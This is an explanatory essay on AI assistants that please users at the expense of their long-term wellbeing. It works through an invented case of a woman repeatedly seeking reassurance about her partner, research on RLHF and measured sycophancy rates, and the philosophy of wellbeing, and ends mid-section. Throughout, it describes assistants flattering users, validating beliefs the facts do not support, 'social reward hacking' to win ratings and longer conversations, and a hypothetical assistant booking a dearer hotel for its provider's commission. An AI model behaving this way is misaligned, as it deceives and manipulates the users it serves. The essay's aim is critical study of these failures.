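# AI assistants that give people what they want at the expense of their long-term interests

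## What is the worry about assistants that give people what they ask for?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that advises a person or acts for them. Companies train these systems largely on people's judgements of which answers they like better, and many users consult the same assistant for months about work, health, money and the people close to them. Critics worry that such an assistant can satisfy every request and still leave its user worse off in the long run. A related worry is that the help may benefit the provider (the company that trains or runs the assistant and earns money from it) but harm the user.

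An invented example illustrates both worries. Ruth's partner, Paul, has been distant since April, and she means to ask him about it. Instead, every few days she pastes his latest messages into her assistant and asks it to confirm that he still cares. The assistant replies that busy people write short messages and that "sleep well x" is a sign of affection. Ruth feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up. In November she still hasn't talked to Paul, and she wishes she had done so in the spring.

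Nothing in the story requires the assistant to be wrong about Paul. If he does still care, one conversation in April might have spared Ruth seven months of worry. If he doesn't, she has spent those months in a relationship that was ending. Either way she got what she asked for, liked it, and would have been better off with something else. (Better off by her own later judgement, that is; whether that is the right measure depends on what wellbeing consists in, which philosophers dispute.)

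Real users ask this sort of thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. In one cluster, users asked Claude questions such as "does he love me" over 15 to 200 or more exchanges and accepted its verdicts on their partners. Severe cases, in which a conversation could badly distort someone's beliefs or take over their judgement, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was substantially higher on personal subjects such as relationships. The team looked at each conversation in isolation, so a user like Ruth, who asks one short question every few days, would probably not stand out.

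*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a closer match from psychiatry. A woman in her mid-twenties uploaded screenshots of a text conversation and asked ChatGPT whether a new partner was losing interest. She used it several times a day during uncertain stretches of her life. She reported feeling more confident in the short term but less confident in her own judgement in the long term. The paper covers only one patient, who had an anxiety disorder and a habit of seeking reassurance that predated ChatGPT, and Armstrong does not claim a causal link.

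*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) gives the clinical explanation for why a comforting answer needs repeating. Reassurance ends the discomfort before the person can find out that the feared thing doesn't happen, or that not knowing is bearable, so the doubt returns. Relatives tire of the same question and push back, but an assistant will answer the fortieth time as readily as the first. Zaboski and his colleagues offer the part about assistants as an untested hypothesis, and they think it fits obsessive–compulsive disorder best. How far it applies to someone who is merely worried, like Ruth, is unknown.

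### Two gaps

Ruth's problem is that what she wants tonight differs from what will serve her by November. This gap over time is different from the provider gap, which is between Ruth's interests and those of the company behind the assistant. The two are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other.

If Ruth ran a free model on her own laptop, nobody would earn anything from her visits, but she could still ask for comfort every few days, get it, and lose the same seven months. If she paid a company a flat monthly fee, her extra conversations would cost the company money and her habit would still do her no good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) covers such cases. It distinguishes four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and lists the ways in which an assistant can favour one of them disproportionately at another's expense.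 The list includes favouring the developer over the user. It also has a separate entry for harm to the user that benefits nobody, with the gradual loss of a skill as one example.

The provider gap can also occur on its own. Suppose Ruth decides to talk to Paul after all and asks the assistant to book a quiet weekend away for it. A decent hotel at a fair price is both what she wants tonight and what she will be glad of in November. The assistant books one that costs £60 more and pays the provider a commission. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, treats the relation between user and developer as a moral matter in its own right. The developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and how strongly it encourages people to use it more, and more often, and the user cannot inspect those decisions. Lange argues that developers therefore owe users fiduciary duties,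 the kind that bind trustees and company directors, and that a developer can breach them without harming anyone. On that view, a provider that tuned the assistant to keep Ruth coming back would have wronged her even if she had rung Paul in May and all had gone well.

When both gaps are present, each makes the other worse. If the provider earns more when Ruth returns, it profits from the comforting answer, and nobody at the company has much reason to find out what happened in November. Meanwhile, her thumbs-ups look like evidence that the company is serving her well. The remedies can also conflict. If a provider lets its assistant set aside Ruth's requests for her own good, it also gains more room to steer her, so the further the assistant departs from what she asks, the more she depends on the provider's loyalty.

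### Six things to aim at

If doing whatever Ruth asks is the wrong target, designers could choose from several others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things designers could align an AI system with. The table below gives Gabriel's definitions, slightly reworded, and the right-hand column applies them to Ruth.

| Target | What the assistant does | In Ruth's case |
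|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It confirms that Paul cares, since that is what she told it to confirm. |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | If she means to find out where she stands, it tells her how little the messages show. If she means to be soothed, it soothes her. |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | She returns for comfort and ignores hints about a talk, so it supplies the comfort and drops the hints. |
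| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It allows for what she overlooks, such as how fast the comfort wears off, and probably offers to help her plan the talk. |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for her, objectively speaking | It puts her relationships and independence ahead of tonight's mood and urges her to speak to Paul. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | It also considers Paul, who never agreed to have his messages analysed, and it won't shade the truth to be kind. |

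Roughly, an assistant following the top half of the table would comfort Ruth, and one following the bottom half would push her towards Paul. The kind of evidence also changes about halfway down. A provider can record what Ruth types and how often she returns, but someone has to judge what she would want if she were well informed.

Gabriel finds a weakness in every row. Literal obedience can harm the person being obeyed, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Understanding intentions perfectly doesn't help when the intention itself is misinformed or irrational. Gabriel's doubts about revealed preferences are the most relevant to Ruth. The same behaviour fits many different sets of wants, and she might visit because she dreads conflict, because she enjoys the chats, or because she wants above all to keep Paul. Behaviour is also poor evidence of what people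 want in situations that rarely arise, and talks of this kind are rare. People choose things that harm them because they don't know the effect or because they give the future much less weight than the present. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that deprived people with little hope may learn to want less. After half a year of short messages, Ruth may expect nothing more than "sleep well x".

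Going by informed preferences avoids some of these errors, but Ruth might still prefer to put off the talk even if she had all the facts and were thinking clearly. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself. Appealing to her interests avoids this problem, and he thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of wellbeing (health, security, relationships, autonomy). But her interests don't settle what the assistant owes Paul. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that let the user direct the assistant within limits, and then has to address who chooses those principles.

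### How preference-based training works

In practice, companies have built assistants largely from the more observable items on that list. A company first trains a language model on a very large amount of text. People then pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The company uses many of these picks to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely it is that people would pick the higher-scoring answer. The company then adjusts the assistant over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

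A rater might compare two answers to Ruth. One tells her that Paul clearly still cares. The other tells her that nobody could know this from a few texts, and asks what is stopping her from raising it with him. The rater sees only one exchange from one evening, and nothing from November. The rater may also be someone other than Ruth. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that raters' preferences can shape how a model treats people quite unlike them.

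The score is thus a measurable proxy for a goal that is hard to measure, and often a good one. When someone asks for a train timetable or a spreadsheet formula, the answer they prefer is usually the one that helps them, and they find out within minutes if it isn't. The proxy is weakest when it takes people a long time to find out whether an answer was good.

Sharma and colleagues note that companies no longer train assistants on ratings alone, but also use material generated from written statements of how the assistant should behave. They say that human feedback still plays a central part, that most of the data capture short-term preferences, and that such feedback can encourage sycophancy (agreement, praise or validation that the facts do not justify). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought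 guidance about their own lives. The company's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them overall and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Sometimes Claude had helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. Anthropic then added invented relationship conversations to the training of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and measured half the rate of its predecessor. The company can't say how much of the drop came from the new data, but the figures suggest that sycophancy in such systems can be reduced.

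### One person, one assistant, many months

This would matter less if Ruth had asked only once. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that a lasting relationship between user and assistant changes the problem. They borrow three marks of a close relationship from social psychology: past exchanges influence later ones, each side's behaviour affects how things turn out for the other, and neither side can be replaced without loss. Memory lets past exchanges influence later ones, and personalisation, the adaptation of an assistant to a single user, makes the assistant harder to replace. Ruth's assistant has the whole history of Paul's job and the quarrel in March, and with a new assistant she would have to start again. When Kirk and colleagues wrote, most assistants began each session with little or no memory of earlier ones.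 By August 2026, Lange described months of use, with custom instructions and a store of personal context, as ordinary.

Standard alignment methods treat a person's goals as fixed and train the assistant to learn them. According to Kirk and colleagues, this assumption fails over long use because talking to the assistant changes what people want and how they judge its answers. Ruth wanted to know what was wrong in April, but by September she wants a message that lets her sleep, partly because she has got into the habit of asking. After dozens of charitable readings of Paul's texts, she may also have come to see such readings as accurate. When she gives a response a thumbs-up, she is then judging the assistant by a standard it helped to set.

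Kirk and colleagues use the term socioaffective alignment for the attempt to fit an assistant to a person's goals while accounting for this mutual influence. They call the corresponding failure social reward hacking, in which an assistant uses social cues such as flattery to shape what a user wants and believes, in ways that bring short-term rewards (longer conversations, better ratings) but harm the user's psychological wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. Their paper is conceptual, and they say that the mutual influence has received surprisingly little empirical study and that most research on how people respond to machines is based on single sessions.

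Kirk and colleagues also describe three dilemmas that arise within one person, and tie each to a basic psychological need. One is the conflict between the present self and the future self. Should the assistant cater to what Ruth wants now or challenge it for her later benefit, and how much should her relief tonight count against her regret in November? The need here is competence, which includes the ability to change one's circumstances as well as to put up with them. One possible design they mention is deliberate friction, a small obstacle between the user and the easy answer. Memory could help with that, because an assistant that keeps a record of earlier sessions could recognize a repeated request and point out that Ruth has been making it since April.

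Autonomy raises a harder problem. If months of conversation with the assistant have shaped what Ruth wants, it is unclear which of her wants are her own. An assistant that talked her into confronting Paul would be influencing her as much as one that soothed her. Kirk and colleagues admit that it is still hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. The last dilemma is about relatedness, the need to belong. An assistant's company can ease loneliness, but company without friction may leave people less able to handle conflict and compromise with each other. Ruth is already spending evenings with the assistant instead of talking to Paul.

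### Alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and Google DeepMind extend the worry to current alignment practice as a whole. They define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They argue that RLHF and similar methods rely on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society over time. They review research on thinking, relationships, emotion, and identity and agency. In each area, they describe immediate benefits that show up in ratings and harms that build up through repeated use and mostly do not. They consider training on written principles only a partial answer because it still generally deals with one output at a time. Long-term studies of users tend to appear after a company has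 built the model and rarely change what it trains the next one to do.

The point about what the training signal leaves out is hard to dispute, but the claim that harm follows is less certain. Denton and colleagues present no new data, and they acknowledge how difficult it is to trace a change in someone's life to a model's behaviour when so many other things affect that person. They also say that the behaviours training encourages are not the only cause of the risks they describe, and that training is one of many points of intervention.

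Ruth's case supports their point. She asked for the comfort, a well-meaning friend might have given it to her, and Paul could have spoken up himself. An assistant trained without any ratings, which merely followed instructions, would still have told her that he cares. Training on approval did not create Ruth's wish to hear this, though it can strengthen an assistant's tendency to say it, for every user at once.

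Serving people's long-term interests doesn't have to be unpleasant for them. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that practising with an AI can make people more confident in difficult conversations with other people. They don't want developers to give up immediate usefulness or replace people's preferences with a single fixed idea of what is good for them, and they recognise the risk of paternalism (overriding or steering someone's choice for that person's own good). In April, an assistant could have given Ruth a kind word and offered to rehearse her opening sentence to Paul, and she might well have given that a thumbs-up too.

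## Is getting what you want the same as faring well?

In November Ruth wishes she had spoken to Paul in the spring, but she might have regretted speaking up too, so her regret doesn't prove that comforting her was a mistake. To decide whether it was, we need a view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this wellbeing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to useful for getting something else. Clean water, for example, is good for Ruth because it keeps her healthy, while a theory of wellbeing is about the things that are good for her in themselves.

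Most discussion still divides theories of well-being as Derek Parfit did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonistic theories say a life goes well if the person enjoys it, desire-fulfilment theories say it goes well if the person gets what they want, and objective-list theories say it goes well if it contains certain good things, whether or not the person wants them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more detailed division but calls Parfit's the standard one.

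### Three accounts of a good life

Hedonists imagine the things other people call good, such as knowledge or the experience of beauty, without any enjoyment or the slightest wish that they continue. They see nothing left that could be good for anyone, and conclude that the enjoyment was what mattered. But they have difficulty saying what enjoyment is, because quenching a thirst, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no feeling in common. Parfit suggests that an experience is pleasant, in the sense that matters, if the person wants it while having it. He calls this theory preference-hedonism. It can explain why Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life. He preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria, so on this theory the torment was better for him.

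The hardest case for a hedonist is a deception that is never discovered. If only experience counts, a lie does no harm to someone who never finds out about it and for whom it never changes how anything feels. (The best-known version is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person a lifetime of pleasant illusions.) Suppose the assistant could keep Ruth convinced until she died that Paul loved her, and Paul kept up the pretence. A hedonist would say that the deception had not harmed her.

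A desire theorist would, because Ruth wants Paul to care about her, and a false belief that he does leaves that want unmet. In its simplest form, stated in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the view is that getting what they want is good in itself for people, and not getting it is bad in itself. The best argument for it is that a person's good shouldn't be foreign to her. Peter Railton, quoted in Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), held that what is good for someone must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive. He thought that denying this would result in "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

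*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) sets out the simplest version of the view that faring well is getting what you want. This version counts only basic desires, the ones a person has for something for its own sake. If she gets the thing while she still wants it, her wellbeing rises by the strength of the desire, and if she doesn't get it, her wellbeing falls by the same amount. The value of her life is the total of these gains and losses, regardless of what she wants.

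Objective-list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list counts moral goodness, the use of reason, the development of one's abilities, knowledge and the awareness of beauty as good, and betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity as bad. The theorists' best argument is that people don't want to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas the desire theory says it is bad for them because they don't want it. Many people find the list theorists' explanation more natural. The hardest case for the list theory is someone who has all the good things on the list but is unmoved by any of them, since it is difficult to believe that her life is going wonderfully for her.

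Parfit doesn't choose between the three theories, but he ends by suggesting that they could be combined. What is good for people may be to have knowledge, love and the rest while strongly wanting just those things, with having them and wanting them each worth little alone. Philosophers now call this a hybrid theory.

### Hard cases for the desire theory

Of the three theories, the desire theory deserves the most attention because it is closest to how companies train assistants. Its critics have collected many examples of desires that are hard for it to account for.

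In one of Parfit's examples, he meets a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. Philosophers still call this person the stranger on the train, because in an earlier version they meet on a train. The two never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. The simplest desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He proposes counting only desires about one's own life. On this view, a father in exile who wants his children to do well is no worse off if, unknown to him, an avalanche kills one of them. But he is worse off if their lives fail because of how he brought them up, since he wanted to be a successful parent.

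Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that this leaves out too much. A devoted fan wants her team to win, and the win seems good for her although it isn't about her life. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes instead that a satisfied desire benefits people only if they are aware, and don't merely believe, that it is satisfied. That would solve the problem of the stranger. It would also mean that Ruth might not benefit even if the assistant is right that Paul cares, because the assistant is guessing from a few texts, and someone who believes a lucky guess is arguably not aware that it is true. She might become aware of it if she learned it from Paul.

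No repair is generally accepted, and in 2005 Heathwood thought the simple theory was probably false for this reason. But the objection does little to weaken the case for asking people what they want, because most of what they ask an assistant for concerns their own lives and they can see whether they got it.

Parfit's case of the addict is more troubling. He proposes to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour, and he will give you all the drug you ever need. The injections feel neither good nor bad. Your preference not to be an addict is only mild, because the addiction inconveniences you so little. Parfit thinks the drug would not improve your life at all, but a theory that adds fulfilled desires and subtracts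 unfulfilled ones implies that it would. If each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and your daily wish to be free of it has a strength of 2 (the numbers are invented), you gain 8 points a day, or nearly 3,000 in a year.

A theory can't simply ignore every desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain intensely wants it to stop, and she would prefer not to have that desire either, so the theory would imply that her pain isn't bad for her. Parfit's own answer is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. If you prefer on the whole not to be addicted, your cravings no longer count separately. A provider that totals Ruth's thumbs-ups is counting her preferences about individual mornings. Her wish not to have spent seven months like this is a global preference, and it wouldn't show up in any single session.

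Heathwood thinks the case fails. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience you strongly want while you are having it is pleasant, so the injections must be pleasant. With pleasant, harmless injections that never run out, the addict looks like someone who craves a coffee every morning and always gets one. In his 2019 paper, Heathwood adds a distinction between being drawn to something and merely being disposed to go and get it. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but has no interest in hearing it. Heathwood thinks wants matter to wellbeing only when we are drawn to what we want. The addict therefore gains from the injections if he looks forward to them and enjoys them, but not if he injects himself the way the man turns on radios.

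This reply is weakest on the addict's wish to be free. Heathwood compares that wish to the scruples of someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her disapproving of innocent pleasures, but a wish not to depend on a supplier seems less foolish than that. Still, his distinction matters for assistants, because a usage log shows only that Ruth came back. She may have been glad to, or she may have opened the app at midnight with a sinking feeling because she couldn't leave the question alone. Her habit, unlike the addict's, also harms her in ways that count as harm on every theory of well-being.

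Parfit has a further argument against adding up small satisfactions. He would rather have fifty superb years than an endless life barely worth living, even though that life's few small pleasures a day must eventually add up to more. Heathwood replies that a hundred years at 95 per cent of the quality seems better than fifty at full quality, and that two hundred years, each slightly less good again, seem better than a hundred. Enough of these steps lead to the long drab life, and if every step was an improvement, that life is better than the fifty superb years. Twenty-five doublings already make about 1.7 billion years, and intuitions about such a span deserve little trust. Whoever is right, Ruth's sixty or so evenings of comfort are far too few to raise the puzzle.

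The most famous hard case for the desire theory is John Rawls's example of a man who wants above all to count the blades of grass in parks and well-trimmed lawns. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but would still rather count. He has the facts and has made no mistake, so on the desire theory counting is best for him. Parfit also describes someone whose strongest desire, even when fully informed, is to cause as much pain as he can without anyone finding out.

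Heathwood accepts both results. He thinks a life can rank low for achievement, dignity or virtue and still be good for the person who leads it, and that refusing to let the man count blades of grass would harm him. He also thinks part of what outrages us about people who delight in cruelty is that they are doing well. This answer is coherent, but it makes wellbeing narrower than what many people have in mind when they hope their children's lives will go well. Parfit anticipates another reply, that nobody real is like this, and rejects it because a theory that gives the wrong answer in an imagined case is wrong, even if it never misleads anyone in practice. That is a fair point about whether the theory is true, but someone who designs assistants can accept a measure that fails only in cases like the grass counter's.

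The cases drawn from deprivation are real, however. Jon Elster named the problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He contrasted the fox, who changes his mind without being aware of it, with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Amartya Sen described the same problem in deprived people who learn to want less, and he and Martha Nussbaum applied the point especially to women. A woman who has never had enough food, schooling or safety may report that she is content. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, she is doing well, and lowering people's hopes is an easy way to help them. Nussbaum responds with a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and ties with others, which she thinks a society owes its members regardless of what they have come to expect.

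Heathwood's paper discusses wants with a suspicious origin, such as a desire for a gadget that comes from a late-night infomercial, though it doesn't discuss deprivation. He thinks a want's origin alone doesn't make satisfying it worthless. If the buyer likes the gadget and can afford it, it was good for him. Heathwood also compares a man who likes piped music with his twin, who likes Mozart. Someone who will never be able to afford concerts is probably better off with the simpler taste, but someone who could have more may be worse off with it, because finer things can hold his interest longer and he would want them more strongly.

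On this reasoning, adapting to a bad situation is a loss when a better one was within reach. A desire theorist can explain why the contented woman's life would go better if she had more and wanted more. But the theory doesn't imply that she is badly off as she is, and list theories are strongest on this point. Ruth's situation is far milder, but any contentment she feels by autumn is poor evidence that she has enough.

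### What Ruth would want if she knew more

If you are thirsty and want to drink from a river that you don't know is polluted, getting what you want may be bad for you. The obvious solution is to count what you would want if you knew. Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and could imagine them vividly. Parfit points out that Sidgwick went on to reject this definition. Sidgwick thought the person's desires also had to be in harmony with reason, which brings in a value judgement that the definition was meant to avoid.

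Railton refined this view in the 1980s. On his account, Ruth's good depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want the actual Ruth to want. This can differ from what the informed Ruth would want for herself. She already knows how Paul feels, so she has no reason to ask him, but she might well want the uninformed Ruth to ask. Philosophers call such accounts ideal-advisor theories. They have an appeal for anyone building an assistant, because the assistant could try to act as the advisor.

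David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections in the mid-1990s that still trouble these accounts. To compare the lives open to Ruth, the advisor has to know what each would be like to live, and Sobel argued that no single person could. Living some lives partly consists in not knowing about the others, so an advisor who remembers a divorce can't fully grasp the life of someone who has never doubted her marriage. If she tries the lives one at a time and forgets each before the next, it is unclear which of her changing reactions should count. Rosati objected that someone who had absorbed all that information would be a very different person from Ruth, and Ruth could reasonably ask why that person's wants should decide what is good for her.

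Heathwood thinks the simple theory doesn't need this repair. Quenching your thirst at the river is good for you in itself, since until you fall ill, your life goes better than it would have without the drink. But the illness frustrates many of your other desires, so you end up with less satisfaction overall than if you hadn't drunk. The simple theory therefore already implies that drinking was a bad idea, without appealing to what a better-informed person would want. The same reasoning applies to someone who knows he needs the dentist but stays away because he dreads the drill.

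This is a persuasive account of ordinary mistakes, and it fits Ruth well. Each comforting answer does her a little good, but the seven months they helped to fill may be a large loss, judged only by what she herself wants over that time. But the account doesn't help Ruth on the night itself, because applying it means predicting how the two lives would go, and an assistant that has read only Paul's side of a text exchange is far from able to do that.

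### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that people's preferences are often good evidence of their wellbeing, but that wellbeing doesn't consist in getting what one prefers. Most people care how their own lives go and know more about them than anyone else does, so an observer can usually learn something about what is good for them from what they choose. On this view, economists can go on using preferences without first settling what wellbeing is.

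The evidence is therefore poor when people have false beliefs, when their judgement is impaired or manipulated, and when they are choosing for another person's sake. In an example from Heathwood's 2019 paper, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, but you claim to be full and let your friend have it. You did what you chose to do and never regret it, but the benefit was your friend's. Heathwood also describes a smoker who spends a horrible month giving up, choosing at every moment not to light a cigarette. An observer who treated each choice as a sign of how well things were going for the smoker at the time would think the month was going very well.

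On the evidential view, how much to trust a user's preference depends on the case. Ruth's choice between two train timetables is good evidence of what serves her. Her preference for the answer that Paul still cares is weaker evidence, because she is upset, may be wrong about how long the comfort will last, and has little information about whether he does. But the view leaves open what preferences are evidence of, and so what should count against them.

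### Which Ruth should decide?

The question becomes harder when a person's wants change, as Ruth's did between April and September. In November, she wishes she had wanted something else in September.

Parfit has an argument against letting the latest Ruth decide merely because she comes last. Suppose he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. It doesn't follow that he had the better evening. He might never have regretted going to the party either, and if a lack of regret were enough, each evening would be better than the other. The comparison also has to include how glad he would have been if he had gone to the party. If he would have been only mildly glad, and is very glad that he read *King Lear*, he chose well. Ruth's regret is therefore half of the evidence, and the other half is how she would feel now if she had spoken up.

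Parfit's approach measures each possible life by the wants the person would have in it. In his guide to the appendix, Heathwood tests this with an offer from an eccentric billionaire. You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, make new friends you have no wish to meet, and take up a career that bores you, and you could never go back. You would also take a pill that gradually made you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up getting far more of what you wanted than you do now.

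Almost nobody would accept the billionaire's offer. One could explain this by judging every life by the wants a person actually has, but that has odd results in other cases. It implies that someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine, but would love it if she did, is better off with her usual dull dinner. It also implies that accepting the offer would change whether the new life was better for you, because the new wants would then be your actual ones. Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for you, but he would still refuse it, and he denies that this is irrational. Krister Bykvist defends a related view that relies on global preferences.

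L. A. Paul, a philosopher known for her work on transformative experience, doubts that people can make such comparisons in advance. Becoming a parent, for instance, teaches people things they could not have known before and changes what they care about, so they can't choose by predicting how well the outcome will suit them. She suggests that they may have to choose partly on whether they want to find out who they would become. Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person deciding now should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. That seems right for Ruth, but she still has to decide how much weight to give each self.

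These philosophers mostly have in mind people who decide for themselves, but the situation is different when someone else controls the pill. A provider that measures its success by how satisfied Ruth is can succeed by meeting the wants she already has or by changing them to fit what it offers, and her rating doesn't show which it did. Even on Heathwood's theory, which allows that a person may gain from new wants whatever produced them, it doesn't follow that anyone is permitted to produce them, because he insists that a theory of wellbeing doesn't by itself settle what anyone ought to do.

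Changing what people want is not wrong in itself. Friends do it when they introduce each other to a new food or hobby. Elster's contrast offers a rough test, which is whether the change happens without the person's knowledge. If Ruth asks for help becoming braver about difficult conversations and comes to want them more, she has directed the change herself. But she probably hasn't noticed if months of soothing answers have made her want less from Paul.

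### Preferentism in AI

The desire theory has another name, preferentism, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, borrow it for a cluster of assumptions that they find throughout research on aligning AI with human values. They state four:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a single numerical scale can represent.
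- Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is), and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- An AI system aligned with one person does what best satisfies that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with many people does what best satisfies their preferences combined.

A common way to put the assumption about behaviour into mathematics is a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

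$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The chance that someone picks option *c* rises exponentially with *U*, the value she expects to get from it. The number β measures how consistent her choices are. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick what she values most. If Ruth chooses a comforting answer over a probing one nine times out of ten, and β is 1, the formula implies that she values the comforting answer about 2.2 units more, even if she chose it out of dread.

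Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human error is systematic, not random noise of this kind. They also doubt that a single scale can measure everything people value. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Methods that treat the value of a course of events as the sum of a reward at each step also can't easily represent a preference about how the steps relate to each other, such as the wish to keep a promise. Parfit made much the same objection to adding up the addict's mornings.

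Their deeper objection is that preferences themselves need explaining. A preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences by judging the options in several respects, such as whether they are honest, kind or helpful, and then weighing those judgements against each other where they can. An assistant that learns only the final ranking doesn't learn the reasons behind it, so it will struggle to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation.

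The remaining assumptions draw separate criticisms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Matching one person's preferences has no clear meaning once those preferences change or conflict, as Ruth's do. The combination of everyone's preferences may not reflect anyone's welfare.

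They propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role. A system with a narrow task would answer to the standards of that task, and a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant. The people whom the system affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. An advantage of this approach is that people can agree on standards without sharing a theory of the good life, as doctors and tutors do. But those professions took a long time to develop their standards, and nobody has yet settled what a good assistant is. For example, it's unclear whether one should simply type Ruth's letter, as a good secretary would, or ask whether she really wants to send it, as a good friend would. The paper is deliberately broad, and its authors don't claim to have a decisive argument for any of its points.

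Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how widely researchers hold these assumptions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They gathered the papers by looking at what cited four influential ones. Three of those four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the sample probably favored work on preferences. The method doesn't explain the missing definitions as easily, because the team kept only papers that treated values as a central concern.

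Preferences are easier to defend than their critics usually allow, partly because they are at least partly observable. Anyone with the records can check whether Ruth chose the comforting answer, but a claim about her true good is much harder to check. Heathwood rightly remarks that a theory of welfare isn't more likely to be true because it makes welfare easier to measure, but a company's claim to have served its users is worth more if outsiders can test it. Preferences also allow for disagreement about what makes a life good. A monk and a stockbroker would give different answers, and an assistant that goes by what each of them wants doesn't have to decide who is correct.

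Perhaps the strongest argument is about power. If Ruth misjudges what is good for her, she bears most of the harm and can change her mind. If a provider builds a mistaken account of the good life into an assistant that millions of people use, they all get the same mistake and none can easily correct it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a provider also decides which preferences to collect. Learning from Ruth's thumbs-up tonight, and not from what she would tell a researcher in November, is already a decision about whose judgement counts. This justifies asking for better records of what people want over time, but not ignoring what they want.

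### Where the theories agree about Ruth

A hedonist would compare how the two courses felt. If Paul still cares, speaking up in April means a nervous evening for Ruth but saves her months of doubt, and the assistant's comfort was too brief to make up for those months. If he doesn't, the conversation brings the pain sooner, in spring, and whether she gains depends on how quickly she would have recovered. A desire theorist would probably reach the same verdict for a different reason. Each comforting answer satisfied a want that soon came back, while her stronger desire to know where she stood went unmet the whole time.

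An objective list theorist counts knowledge and mutual love for more than peace of mind, and would say that Ruth lost something every month she put off asking, even if she had never minded. If she had stayed comfortable for forty years with a partner who didn't love her, and had never found out, a hedonist could call it a good life. A desire theorist who counts whether her desires were actually fulfilled, and not only whether she believed they were, would say that she had missed what she most wanted. If she had stopped wanting love altogether, only the list theorist would still be sure that something was missing.

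Such cases are rare, and Heathwood points out that the theories agree about most ordinary cases. People tend to want and enjoy the things on a typical objective list, such as friends, knowledge and the use of their abilities. An assistant that helped Ruth find out where she stood with Paul would therefore probably do her good on any of these theories. The theories also agree that what matters is how her life goes over time. Even on the simplest desire theory, which takes her wants exactly as they are, getting something she wants in May can leave her worse off by November.

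## Can an assistant learn what is good for people from what they choose?

Most of the evidence a provider has about Ruth is a record of what she does. When someone picks one thing over another she could have had, economists say she has revealed a preference for it. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 so that economists could study what people buy without guessing at what goes on in their heads. Used that way, the idea only describes behaviour. A company that wants to serve people by watching them has to make the stronger assumption that people are better off with the things they pick.

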